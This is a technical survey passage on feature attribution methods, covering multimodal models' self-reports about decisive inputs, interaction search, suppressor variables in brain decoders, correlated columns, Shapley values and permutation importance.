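Asking the model whether one passage was enough would take less work. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested models' answers to such questions, using ten models that read both text and images. They gave each model two inputs, such as a film's plot summary and its poster, and then each input alone. If only one input reproduced the joint answer, they counted that input as decisive. If each did, they recorded "either", and if neither did, they recorded "both". They then compared these labels with the models' accounts of what each input alone would have supported.

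For film genres, neither input alone reproduced the joint answer in 38 per cent of cases, but the models' accounts implied this in only 14.3 per cent. The models also underestimated how often their answer would change when they had one input and the researchers restored the other. It changed in a median of 70.1 per cent of cases, while the models predicted a change in a median of 9.6 per cent. The actual rate was higher than the predicted rate in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, no answer changed.

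The labels are coarse. "Both" covers complementarity and simple addition. For example, the plot might suggest drama and the poster comedy, and the joint answer might list both genres. The comparison also doesn't include a run with both inputs removed, so a model that always gives the same guess would count as "either". For film genres, a change to one genre in a list counted as a new answer, although a looser rule still gave a median change of 62.9 per cent.

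The models' accounts were, however, better at locating evidence. Researchers had marked which camera views held the evidence for only 55 driving questions. When the models' accounts named a single group of cameras, it was the marked one 97.3 per cent of the time, compared with 86.9 per cent when the behavioural test picked out a single group. A model's account can therefore help locate evidence even if it is a poor guide to what would happen without that evidence.

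### Searching hundreds of sentences for combinations

A thorough test is practical for ten passages. It takes 67 runs to show the model each passage alone, remove each one, remove each of the 45 pairs, and run the model with all ten and with none. For 100 sentences, the same plan takes 5,152 runs and still can't detect when an answer depends on three sentences together.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for such groups without testing each one. Let $f(S)$ be the model's output when only the segments in $S$ are visible. It is always possible to write

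$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

where $T$ runs over every group of segments and $F(T)$ is the weight of that group. For two passages, the weight of the pair is a quarter of the interaction measure from the first section. It is −0.21 when either passage is enough and 0.20 when both are needed, a difference that averaging over random masks would hide, as it did for image regions.

The number of groups doubles with each extra segment, so the search works only if nearly all the weights are close to zero. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) provides some evidence that they are. The strongest 3 to 5 per cent of interactions were enough to reproduce, with little error, a language model's output on every masked version of a prompt. But ten words form 1,024 groups, so even 5 per cent is about 50 groups.

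Kang and colleagues choose the masks with an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering messages sent over a noisy channel. The pattern of changes in the output then identifies the groups with large weights. The method handles about 1,000 segments. On long inputs it predicted the model's output under random masks up to 20 per cent better than methods with one score per segment. In one question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-sentence interaction it found was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary.

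Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that the search takes about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 segments. They cut this roughly tenfold after noticing that when a large group has a strong weight, its smaller subgroups usually do too. They run the model on random masks, train an ensemble of decision trees to predict the outputs, and extract the interactions from the trees. About 200 weights were enough for sentiment classification and image captioning. The predictions were about 15 to 25 per cent better than those of a linear model with one weight per segment. The method does less well when a group matters but its subgroups don't.

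The interactions ProxySPEX finds are also those of the trees, which may differ from the language model's. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) add a correction based on the trees' errors and report lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The correction becomes noisier as the number of segments and the size of the groups grow, so they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 segments.

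A random mask of this kind hides about half the prompt, so these accuracy figures measure how well a method predicts the model's response to heavily damaged text. The model may respond differently when only one passage is missing. Once a search has suggested a group, it is worth running the model twice more, once on the full prompt without that group and once on the group alone.

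## Brain recordings, where a useful channel carries no signal

Removing a channel from a recording of brain activity can ruin a model's prediction even though that channel contains no information about what the model predicts. The opposite can happen with text, where removing a passage that contains the answer to a question may change nothing because another passage contains the answer too.

Researchers record the brain through many channels at once, such as the scalp electrodes in electroencephalography (EEG) or the small blocks of tissue, called voxels, in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). They train a *decoder*, a model that infers from the channels what a person saw, did or intended. Many decoders are linear, so their gradient is the list of their weights. Researchers commonly assumed that the channels with large weights had recorded the relevant brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke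 and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that this assumption can be wrong even when the decoder is perfect.

### An electrode that records only noise

Their simplest example has two channels. The first picks up the signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance:

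$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best decoder is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly. Suppose that $s$ and $d$ are independent with mean zero and variances of 1 and 4. When $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, the channels read 3 and 2, and the decoder returns 1.

The gradient is $(1, -1)$. With a baseline of zero, which is each channel's average reading, blanking channel 1 changes the output from 1 to −2, and blanking channel 2 changes it from 1 to 3. The single occlusions are therefore 3 and −2. Channel 2 is important by both measures, yet a decoder with only channel 2 could do no better than guess. A decoder could explain a fifth of the signal's variance with only channel 1, and all of it with both channels.

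Statisticians call channel 2 a *suppressor variable* because it carries no information about the target by itself but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Joint occlusion, which revealed the redundant pair in the first section, doesn't help here because the model contains no interaction between the channels. Removing both lowers the output by 1, which is the sum of their separate effects (3 and −2). The channels are related only through their correlation in the data.

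A suppressor can have the largest weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two classes differ only in channel 1, but the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice as much weight as channel 1. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for channel 1 alone, 0.04 for channel 2 alone and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to ask how strongly the decoder's output appears in each channel. They write the recording as

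$$x = a f + \text{remainder}$$

and require the remainder to be uncorrelated with $f$. Taking the covariance of both sides with $f$ gives $\mathrm{Cov}(x, f) = a\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$. For a linear decoder with weights $w$, the left side equals $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the channels. The *activation pattern* is therefore

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} = \frac{1}{1}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

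Channel 1 has variance $1 + 4 = 5$, channel 2 has variance 4, and their covariance is 4 because they share the disturbance. Channel 2 scores zero because its covariance with the prediction is zero.

A closely related formula gives the slope of the prediction when one feature moves and the others follow as they do in the data:

$$m_i = \frac{(\Sigma\, \nabla f)_i}{\Sigma_{ii}}$$

When channel 1 is one unit higher, channel 2 is $4/5 = 0.8$ higher on average, so the prediction rises by $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, which is the slope for channel 1. When channel 2 is one unit higher, channel 1 is $4/4 = 1$ higher on average, so the two changes cancel and the slope for channel 2 is 0.

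Unlike the raw gradient, this slope accounts for correlation. In *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009) make the same criticism of plain sensitivity scores, which ignore that a change in one feature usually comes with changes in others. Their measure, FIRM, is the standard deviation of the average prediction as one feature varies. For a linear model with normally distributed features, FIRM equals the absolute value of the slope above times the feature's standard deviation. For a nonlinear model, using the gradient at the average input in this formula gives only an approximation.

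The price is that a score can now go to a feature that the model doesn't use. Consider a worse decoder that simply returns channel 1:

| Measure | Best decoder, $x_1 - x_2$ | Worse decoder, $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Single occlusions at (3, 2) | 3 and −2 | 3 and 0 |
| Activation pattern | (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) |
| Slope when the other channel follows | 0.2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

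The best decoder depends on channel 2, but its pattern assigns that channel zero. The worse decoder's pattern assigns channel 2 a value of 0.8 even though the decoder ignores it, because the decoder's output still contains the disturbance that channel 2 also records. Both patterns are correct, but it would be a mistake to read the second as a map of the signal. Haufe and colleagues warn about this and suggest using the decoder's accuracy to judge whether its pattern is worth interpreting.

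### A reading taken before the response

One kind of speller lets people choose letters by watching them flash in a grid. Its decoder has to tell from the EEG whether the wanted letter has just flashed. *Characterizing multivariate decoding models based on correlated EEG spectral features* (McFarland, 2013) describes a case that McFarland and colleagues reported in 2006, which used two readings from one electrode, one at the moment of the flash and the other 240 milliseconds later. The first reading alone explained 0.4 per cent of the variance in the target ($r^2 = 0.004$) and the second alone explained 7.3 per cent, but the two together, with weights of −0.155 and 0.171, explained 55.9 per cent.

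The brain can hardly have responded to a flash at the moment it appeared. According to McFarland, the first reading served as a baseline. The voltage at an electrode drifts for many reasons, and subtracting the voltage at the time of the flash from the later reading removes much of that drift.

He also analysed EEG from 18 people who had learned to move a cursor with their brain rhythms. The features were the strengths of 24 neighbouring frequencies, and coarse measurement made neighbours highly correlated. The decoder's weights often alternated in sign from one frequency to the next, which sharpened a blurred peak. With finer frequency estimates, the neighbours were less correlated and the alternation faded. In one person, the correlation between the joint model's weights and those of 24 one-frequency models rose from 0.00 to 0.86. Better measurement can therefore remove some suppressors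 before anyone needs an attribution method.

Haufe and colleagues tested their patterns on simulated recordings, where the true map of the signal is known. Each of 100 datasets had 1,000 samples from 64 channels in an 8 by 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a much stronger disturbance appeared in the upper-left and upper-right. The decoders' weights correlated with the true map at 0.44 to 0.76, and the patterns at 0.96 to 0.99. Penalties that favour small or few weights still left large weights in the upper-right corner, where there was no signal.

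The true map is unknown for real brains, but physics allows a partial check. Haufe and colleagues separated five components of the alpha rhythm from an EEG recording of a person resting with closed eyes, taken from an earlier driving study. A single small electrical source inside the head could reproduce each component's pattern almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. The best correlations for the weights were only 0.27 to 0.56. This is good evidence that the patterns, unlike the weights, describe something physical.

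The patterns may add less than this suggests, though. As Haufe and colleagues acknowledge, the pattern for a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the target, which anyone can compute without a decoder. The decoder still predicts better than any one channel, but it doesn't locate the signal any better than these covariances do.

### What a surgeon and an engineer need to know

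Haufe and colleagues describe two users with different needs. A surgeon who must avoid damaging a brain function wants to know where that function originates, while an engineer building a *brain-computer interface*, such as the speller, wants to read the person's intention as accurately as possible.

A large weight on channel 2 would dangerously mislead the surgeon, while a map that scores it zero would mislead the engineer, who has to keep the channel. If the electrode came loose and read zero, the output in the example would jump from 1 to 3. Over many moments, blanking channel 2 would raise the mean squared error from 0 to 4. Shuffling its readings between moments would raise the error to 8, because the old disturbance would stay in channel 1 and the shuffled readings would add another. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and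 colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a similar classification problem, and they also give the suppressor twice as much importance under shuffling as under removal.

Medical records can contain suppressors too. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, imagine a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a physiological marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so it gives sex a large weight. A doctor who saw that weight might wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor. The weight would still be useful to a doctor deciding whether the field for sex could be left blank, because it shows that the model relies on that field.

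Researchers disagree about whether crediting a suppressor is a mistake. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls methods that do so "suppressor attributors", and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats the credit as an error to reduce. The opposing reply is that a suppressor does matter to the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that an explanation can follow what the model uses or respect the correlations in the data, and that the right choice depends on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the distinction. (The choice returns with the table columns, where it affects how to remove a feature.)

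The reply is right that gradients and occlusion measure how much the model depends on its inputs, and the best decoder does depend on channel 2. But that doesn't justify the common habit of reading gradient and occlusion scores as facts about the brain or the disease.

### Testing attribution methods on suppressors

The *Scrutinizing XAI* benchmark tests many methods against the stricter standard, which counts a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the target. Wilming and colleagues reused the layout of Haufe and colleagues' simulation, with 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. They varied the signal strength and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost perfect, so poor accuracy can't explain the errors in their importance maps.

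Each map's score was the chance that it ranked a random pixel with signal above a random pixel without it, so guessing would score 0.5. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case, levelled off near 0.6, as did two methods that shuffle a feature's values. Layer-wise relevance propagation and an approximation to Shapley values did moderately well. Activation patterns, FIRM and two methods that carry patterns back through a network came close to 1.

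The upper-right corner contained only the disturbance, and the lower-left corner contained only the signal. Some methods, including the shuffling methods and relevance propagation, gave the upper-right corner more importance. This ranking may accurately describe the classifier, because it can gain more from cancelling a strong disturbance than from using another patch of signal.

The benchmark partly favours the winners by design, because it defines importance by each pixel's relation to the class, and in these linear data the activation pattern estimates exactly that relation. The results are strong evidence that popular methods don't satisfy this definition, but they can't show that the definition is right. Wilming and colleagues themselves distinguish the features that influence a model (both channels in the two-channel case) from those related to the target (only the first).

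### A watermark on cats and dogs

Suppressors may not be the main source of misleading maps in photographs. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 images of each. In one version of the data, 80 per cent of the dog images and 20 per cent of the cat images had a translucent watermark over part of the picture, so the watermark helped predict the class. In another version, no images had it. In a balanced version, half the images of each class had it, and it could act as a suppressor because a network might use its uninformative parts to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath.

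The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their area under the curve fell from 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance to 0.79 on balanced ones. Networks trained on balanced images scored 0.89 on both.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of relevance propagation. They divided the average absolute score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, whichever version the network had trained on. Across all three versions, the presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether a network had trained on the first version or the balanced one explained only 2 to 3 per cent.

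Networks trained on balanced images gave the watermark less importance than networks that had never seen one, the opposite of what would be expected if suppression had driven the scores. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly respond to *salience*, meaning bright or sharply outlined parts of the test image. In a second study, with animals and vehicles, four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brightened images and less in darkened ones, again largely regardless of training.

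They also reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The networks did about as well as before, but two methods now gave the watermark's area less importance when the bright watermark was present. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three training versions. This fits its formula, which multiplies by a pixel's distance from a baseline. If the baseline is zero, reversing the encoding brings bright pixels close to it.

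High scores for an unfamiliar watermark aren't necessarily wrong. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when the test images had them (0.87 on balanced images, 0.90 on clean ones), so the watermark did affect their outputs. The 2 to 3 per cent is harder to justify, because the two sets of networks clearly behaved differently. But Clark and colleagues did not test the plain gradient or occlusion. Their images would allow an unusually good occlusion test, since each test image existed with and without the watermark. Comparing a network's outputs on the two versions would show how much it relied on the watermark, without using a grey square or guessing what lay under the watermark.

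### Recordings alone do not show causes

Haufe and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases, methods like theirs could help determine where a surgeon can cut. Finding where a signal appears is not enough for this, because a region can reflect a brain function without contributing to it. Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup (2017) demonstrate this in *The right tool for the right question* with two invented brains, for which they set every causal link and assume unlimited data. They compare decoders with *encoding* models, which predict in the other direction, from the experimental variable to each region's activity.

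In the first brain, the experimenter controls a stimulus, such as the brightness of an image. The encoding model recovers the stimulus's true effects on all four regions, which are 1, −2, 1 and 2. The decoder's weights are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, because the visual region already contains everything the others could add about the stimulus.

For the second brain, the question is how four regions produce a person's performance in a movement task. A hidden process drives both the "target" and "compensation" regions. Target activity raises activity in the motor region, and compensation activity lowers it. Only the motor region directly affects performance. The "disturbance" region responds to compensation and motor activity but has no effect on performance.

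| Region | True effect on performance | Encoding model | Decoder with all four | Decoder without motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Compensation | −1 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Motor | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | (left out) |
| Disturbance | 0 | −2.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

The encoding model gives its largest weight to the only region with no effect, and it gives the target region the wrong sign because the hidden process also activates compensation, which outweighs the benefit. Activation patterns have the same errors. For the decoder with all four regions, the formula gives −0.25, −1, 1 and −3, which are the encoding weights multiplied by 1.25.

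Occlusion fails for a different reason. Blanking the compensation channel doesn't change the full decoder's output, since the channel's weight is zero. Shutting down the compensation region in the brain would change activity in the motor region, and therefore performance, but occlusion leaves the recorded motor activity as it was.

Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup conclude that questions about how the brain produces thought and behaviour need causal methods, though encoding and decoding models can still narrow the possibilities. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) gives separate rules for experiments that control a stimulus and experiments that record a response. It also finds that comparing encoding and decoding models on the same data can reveal more about the causal structure than either alone.

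## Table columns that nearly duplicate each other

Waist circumference and body mass index rise and fall together across patients, as do this year's and last year's income across borrowers. Either column in such a pair, unlike a suppressor variable, predicts almost as well alone as the two do together, so a model can rely on either one, or on both, and predict about equally well.

Suppose two columns each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. Model A returns column 1 and ignores column 2. Model B returns the average of the two. Their predictions typically differ by only about 0.07, so they would score almost the same on a test of accuracy. For a person with the value 2 in both columns, both models predict 2.

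| Measure (column 1, column 2) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Occlusion, column set to its mean | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Occlusion, column filled in from the other | 0.02 and 0 | 0.01 and 0.01 |
| Joint occlusion, both columns set to their means | 2 | 2 |

In the third row, the analyst replaces one value with its *conditional mean*, the best estimate of it from the other column. For standardised columns, that estimate is the correlation times the known value, here 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so model A's output falls from 2 to 1.98.

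The gradient and occlusion that replaces a column with its mean agree about both models, and both give model A's unused column a zero despite the correlation of 0.99. The serious disagreement for near-duplicates is between different ways of removing a column.

Both kinds of removal happen in practice. If a software fault writes the average into column 1 for everyone, model A loses its whole prediction for this person, as the second row shows. If a clinic's scale breaks and a nurse estimates the missing entry from the other column, the prediction barely changes. Neither model here contains an interaction, although the third row looks like the redundant pair from the first section. The overlap is in the data, so filling in one column from the other restores most of what the analyst removed.

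### Training again without the column

A third kind of removal deletes the column from the table and trains a new model on the rest. Statisticians call this *leave-one-covariate-out*, where a covariate is a column. Suppose the outcome is column 1 plus some noise. Without column 1, the best new linear model predicts 0.99 times column 2, and the mean squared error rises by $1 - 0.99^2 \approx 0.02$. Removing only column 2 doesn't raise the error. If the outcome instead depends equally on both columns, removing either one raises the error by about 0.005. In either case, removing both columns raises it by about 1.

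The scores are near zero for every column, and they are the same whether the analyst started with model A or model B, because retraining replaces the original model. Retraining measures how well the training method can do on the data without a column. That makes it the right test for deciding whether to keep paying for a measurement, as long as nobody drops both columns because each scored near zero. It can't show which column an existing model uses. ROAR and DiffROAR, the image tests that retrain a network after deleting pixels, have the same limit.

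### Revealing features in every order

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, sort 26 removal methods by three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove features, and how to combine the results. So far we have removed one column at a time and kept all the others, which is the simplest way to combine results.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, explain why hiding one value at a time isn't enough. Their example is the logical expression "1 OR 1", which behaves like a pair of redundant columns. Hiding either value leaves the answer at 1, so both seem irrelevant.

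Their remedy is to look at every subset of the features. Let $v(S)$ be the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. Put the $n$ features in a random order, reveal them one by one, and record how much the expected prediction changes when feature $i$ appears. The average of that change over all orders is the *Shapley value*:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

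where $N$ is the set of all features. For "1 OR 1", suppose that an unknown value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The expected result is ¾ when neither value is known and 1 as soon as one is. Whichever value comes first therefore adds ¼ and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of ⅛. The two scores add up to the ¼ by which the result exceeds the initial expectation.

Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in game theory in 1953, to divide a group's earnings among its members. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the scores add up to the total; features with the same effect on every subset get the same score; a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero; and when two games are added, each feature's scores add too. Computing the scores exactly requires $v$ for all $2^n$ subsets, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the average from a sample of orders.

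With two features, a feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds on its own and how much the prediction drops when only that feature is removed. This average is ½ for every feature in both the product and the redundant pair, so Shapley values, like integrated gradients, can't distinguish the two cases.

### Credit for a column the model never reads

Computing $v(S)$ again requires a choice of removal. The *interventional* version replaces the unknown features with values drawn from the data regardless of the known ones, which for a linear model has the same effect as using the means. The *conditional* version draws them to fit the known ones. For model A and the person with two 2s, the expected predictions are:

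| Columns known | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Column 1 only | 2 | 2 |
| Column 2 only | 0 | 1.98 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The interventional Shapley values are 2 and 0, the same as occlusion to the mean. In the conditional version, column 2 adds 1.98 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it gets 0.99. Column 1 gets the average of 2 and 0.02, which is 1.01. The conditional version therefore assigns nearly half of the prediction to a column that the model doesn't use. Model B's conditional values are 1 and 1, so these scores barely distinguish the two models.

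Filling in a single column used the same conditional mean but gave column 2 a score of zero. The 0.99 credit comes entirely from the case in which column 2 is known and column 1 isn't. Column 2 changes $v$ in that case, so the credit is consistent with the rule that a feature which never changes $v$ gets zero. It breaks only a stricter rule, called *Dummy*, that a feature which never changes the *model's output* should get zero.

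Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, call conditional removal a mistake. They argue that dropping a feature means intervening on the model's inputs, and that intervening on one input doesn't alter the others. SHAP, a widely used program for computing Shapley values, defined them conditionally but used interventional values as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and that later attempts to bring the program closer to its definition made it worse.

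The opposing view is that column 2 deserves its credit because anyone who knows it can nearly reproduce the prediction. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that some researchers welcome such "indirect influence" and others find it paradoxical. The paper finds serious problems with both ways of removing a feature. Conditional removal requires modeling how the features depend on one another, and interventional removal feeds the model inputs unlike its training data.

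The 0.99 is correct as a description of the data, but it is a mistake to conclude from it that changing column 2 would change model A's output.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, by Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, describes a linear model trained on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but when the researchers included it in the explanation, conditional Shapley values still gave it some importance and gave the other columns relatively less.

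Chen and colleagues think this could help detect bias, since a model can depend on a sensitive attribute through columns that correlate with it. They add that a simple correlation analysis could also find such columns. But someone could play down a column's importance by adding near-copies of it to the explanation. If an explanation of model A included a third near-copy, each column's share would fall to about 0.67, although the model hadn't changed.

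### Loan applicants and cancer genes

Chen and colleagues compare the two versions in a case that favours each.

In the first, a bank has refused a loan and the applicant wants to know what to change. A logistic regression was trained to predict default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value, and up to ten were set to their averages in that order to see how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the interventional ranking.

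This result follows from the model's linearity. For a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, the interventional Shapley value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. The log odds in a logistic regression are linear, so the score is exactly the amount by which they change when that feature moves to its mean. The test therefore confirms only the arithmetic, but the argument behind it is sound, because an applicant scored by model A would gain nothing by improving column 2, however much conditional credit that column received.

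Real applicants can't follow the experiment's procedure, though. The features included age, which nobody can set to the average. And when two columns nearly duplicate each other, most real changes move both. For example, if an applicant earns more this year, both income columns go up. Running the model on the application as it would look after a realistic change gives better advice.

In the second case, from biology, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. A Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, much as model A keeps column 1. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered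 more of the 40 at every position in the list than ranking them by interventional ones, and both did better than chance.

A likely reason is that the Lasso sometimes keeps the wrong gene from a correlated group, and spreading the credit restores the right one to the list. Some credit must also reach genes that do nothing. That is acceptable for a laboratory choosing which genes to test next, because an experiment can distinguish genes that are too correlated to separate in the data.

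An *Elastic Net* adds a penalty on squared weights, which encourages correlated features to share the weight, as in model B. Interventional Shapley values for an Elastic Net recovered the causal genes about as well as conditional Shapley values did for the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds on a laptop, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. A researcher who wants correlated features to share the credit can therefore use a model that spreads the weight across them. The gradient will then also show the credit as shared, because it consists of the model's weights.

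### Shuffling a column

*Permutation importance* measures a column over the whole table. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The analyst shuffles one column among the rows, runs the same model again and records how much the average error rises:

$$\text{VI}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(y_i,\, f(x_i \text{ with column } j \text{ shuffled})\big) - L\big(y_i,\, f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

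where $L$ is the loss, such as squared error, and $N$ is now the number of rows. Under squared error, shuffling column 1 costs model A about 2 and shuffling column 2 costs it nothing. Model B loses about 0.5 for each. Moving the two columns together, so that each pair stays intact, costs either model about 2.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) objects that shuffling one correlated column tests the model on rows that don't occur. If a table records both sex and pregnancy, shuffling one produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In the two-column example, the entries in a real row typically differ by about 0.14, and shuffling one column raises that to about 1.4. Occlusion to the mean has the same problem, since it turns $(2, 2)$ into $(0, 2)$, where the entries differ by 14 times the typical amount.

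This does no harm for models A and B, because a linear function continues in a straight line beyond the data, but flexible models don't continue that way. Hooker and Mentch simulated ten features with known weights, including two features with a correlation of 0.9, and trained models on 2,000 cases. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. Linear regression kept the right order.

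They traced the error in a smaller example, where the outcome depends only on column 1, and column 2 is merely correlated with it. A decision tree divides the plane into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each. No training case has a high value in column 1 and a low one in column 2, so the boxes that extend into that corner get their averages from cases outside it. Some trees use cases with high values in both columns, and others use cases with low values in both. As a result, the forest's output in the corner changes with column 2, and shuffling column 2 makes it look important.

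Hooker and Mentch count this as an error because they judge the score against the formula that generated the data. An auditor would judge it against the forest, which does respond to column 2 in that corner, where the two columns disagree. A row can land there when someone inflates one entry on a form but leaves its near-duplicate alone, or when a sensor breaks. An audit of how a model behaves when its inputs disagree therefore needs off-distribution rows. But shuffling produces impossible rows, such as pregnant men, along with plausible faults, so the auditor should choose which off-distribution rows to include.

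As alternatives, Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing new values for a column from its conditional distribution, dropping the column and retraining, or shuffling it and retraining. They prove that for linear models these give nearly the same results, up to a constant factor. Each score is proportional to the squared weight times the variation in the column that the other columns can't predict. For column 1 of model A, drawing from the conditional distribution gives about 0.04 instead of 2. Hooker and Mentch acknowledge that all of these scores shrink when columns are correlated, and their most reliable check is to remove pairs of features together and retrain. The published version of their paper is Hooker, Mentch and Zhou's *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021).

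In a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, ordinary permutation importance made temperature one of the more important of 14 features. When Hooker and Mentch retrained the model after shuffling temperature, it became quite unimportant. The public dataset also records a "feels like" temperature, which the retrained model probably used instead. A rental firm could safely leave out one of the two columns when retraining, but this doesn't mean its current model would still forecast well with a faulty thermometer.

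*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) renews the objection to shuffling, pointing out that shuffled tables contain retired children and people who finished school before they were born. One of its remedies converts each column's values to follow a bell curve, predicts them from the other columns, shuffles only the prediction errors and converts the result back to the original scale. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted columns jointly follow a multivariate bell curve (a *Gaussian copula*).

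They acknowledge that the resulting score measures only the information that a column has and the others lack. They also cite a proof that the unrestricted version, in its squared-error form, is zero if and only if the model doesn't depend on the column. Restricted shuffling loses that guarantee. If column 2 were an exact copy of column 1, model A would get a score of zero for the only column it uses. The word "trustworthy" in the title therefore fits the score better when it is used to study the data than when it is used to audit the model.

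### What a sum of credits can't reveal

Shapley values are hard to turn into advice even without near-duplicate columns. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for flexible models, both Shapley values and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the output.

A single feature is enough to see why. Compare

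$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = \min(3x,\; 4 - x)$$

at $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0. Both functions return 2 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so any method whose scores add up to the difference must give the feature a score of 2 in both. But raising $x$ a little increases $f$ and decreases $g$. Single occlusion also gives 2 both times and fails in the same way. The gradient, 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, is right.

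The theorem requires the attribution method to be *complete*, which is the adding-up property, and *linear*. Here, linear means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score is what its own function would receive alone. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. Finally, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it, as ordinary ReLU networks are.

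Under these conditions, for any score and any local behaviour, some model in the class has both. Suppose a user reads the scores by a rule such as "positive means that raising the feature helps". Take the rule's lowest success rate among models where raising the feature helps, and its lowest among models where it doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues show that these two rates add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

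Conditional Shapley values fail the second condition. In model A, the function of column 2 is zero and would receive zero on its own, but column 2 gets 0.99. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover conditional Shapley values. This gives little reason to trust them more, because with a single feature there is nothing to condition on and the two kinds of Shapley value are the same.

Interventional Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy both of the result's requirements, and that is why they can't answer this question. Sarpong and Commey are therefore wrong to summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

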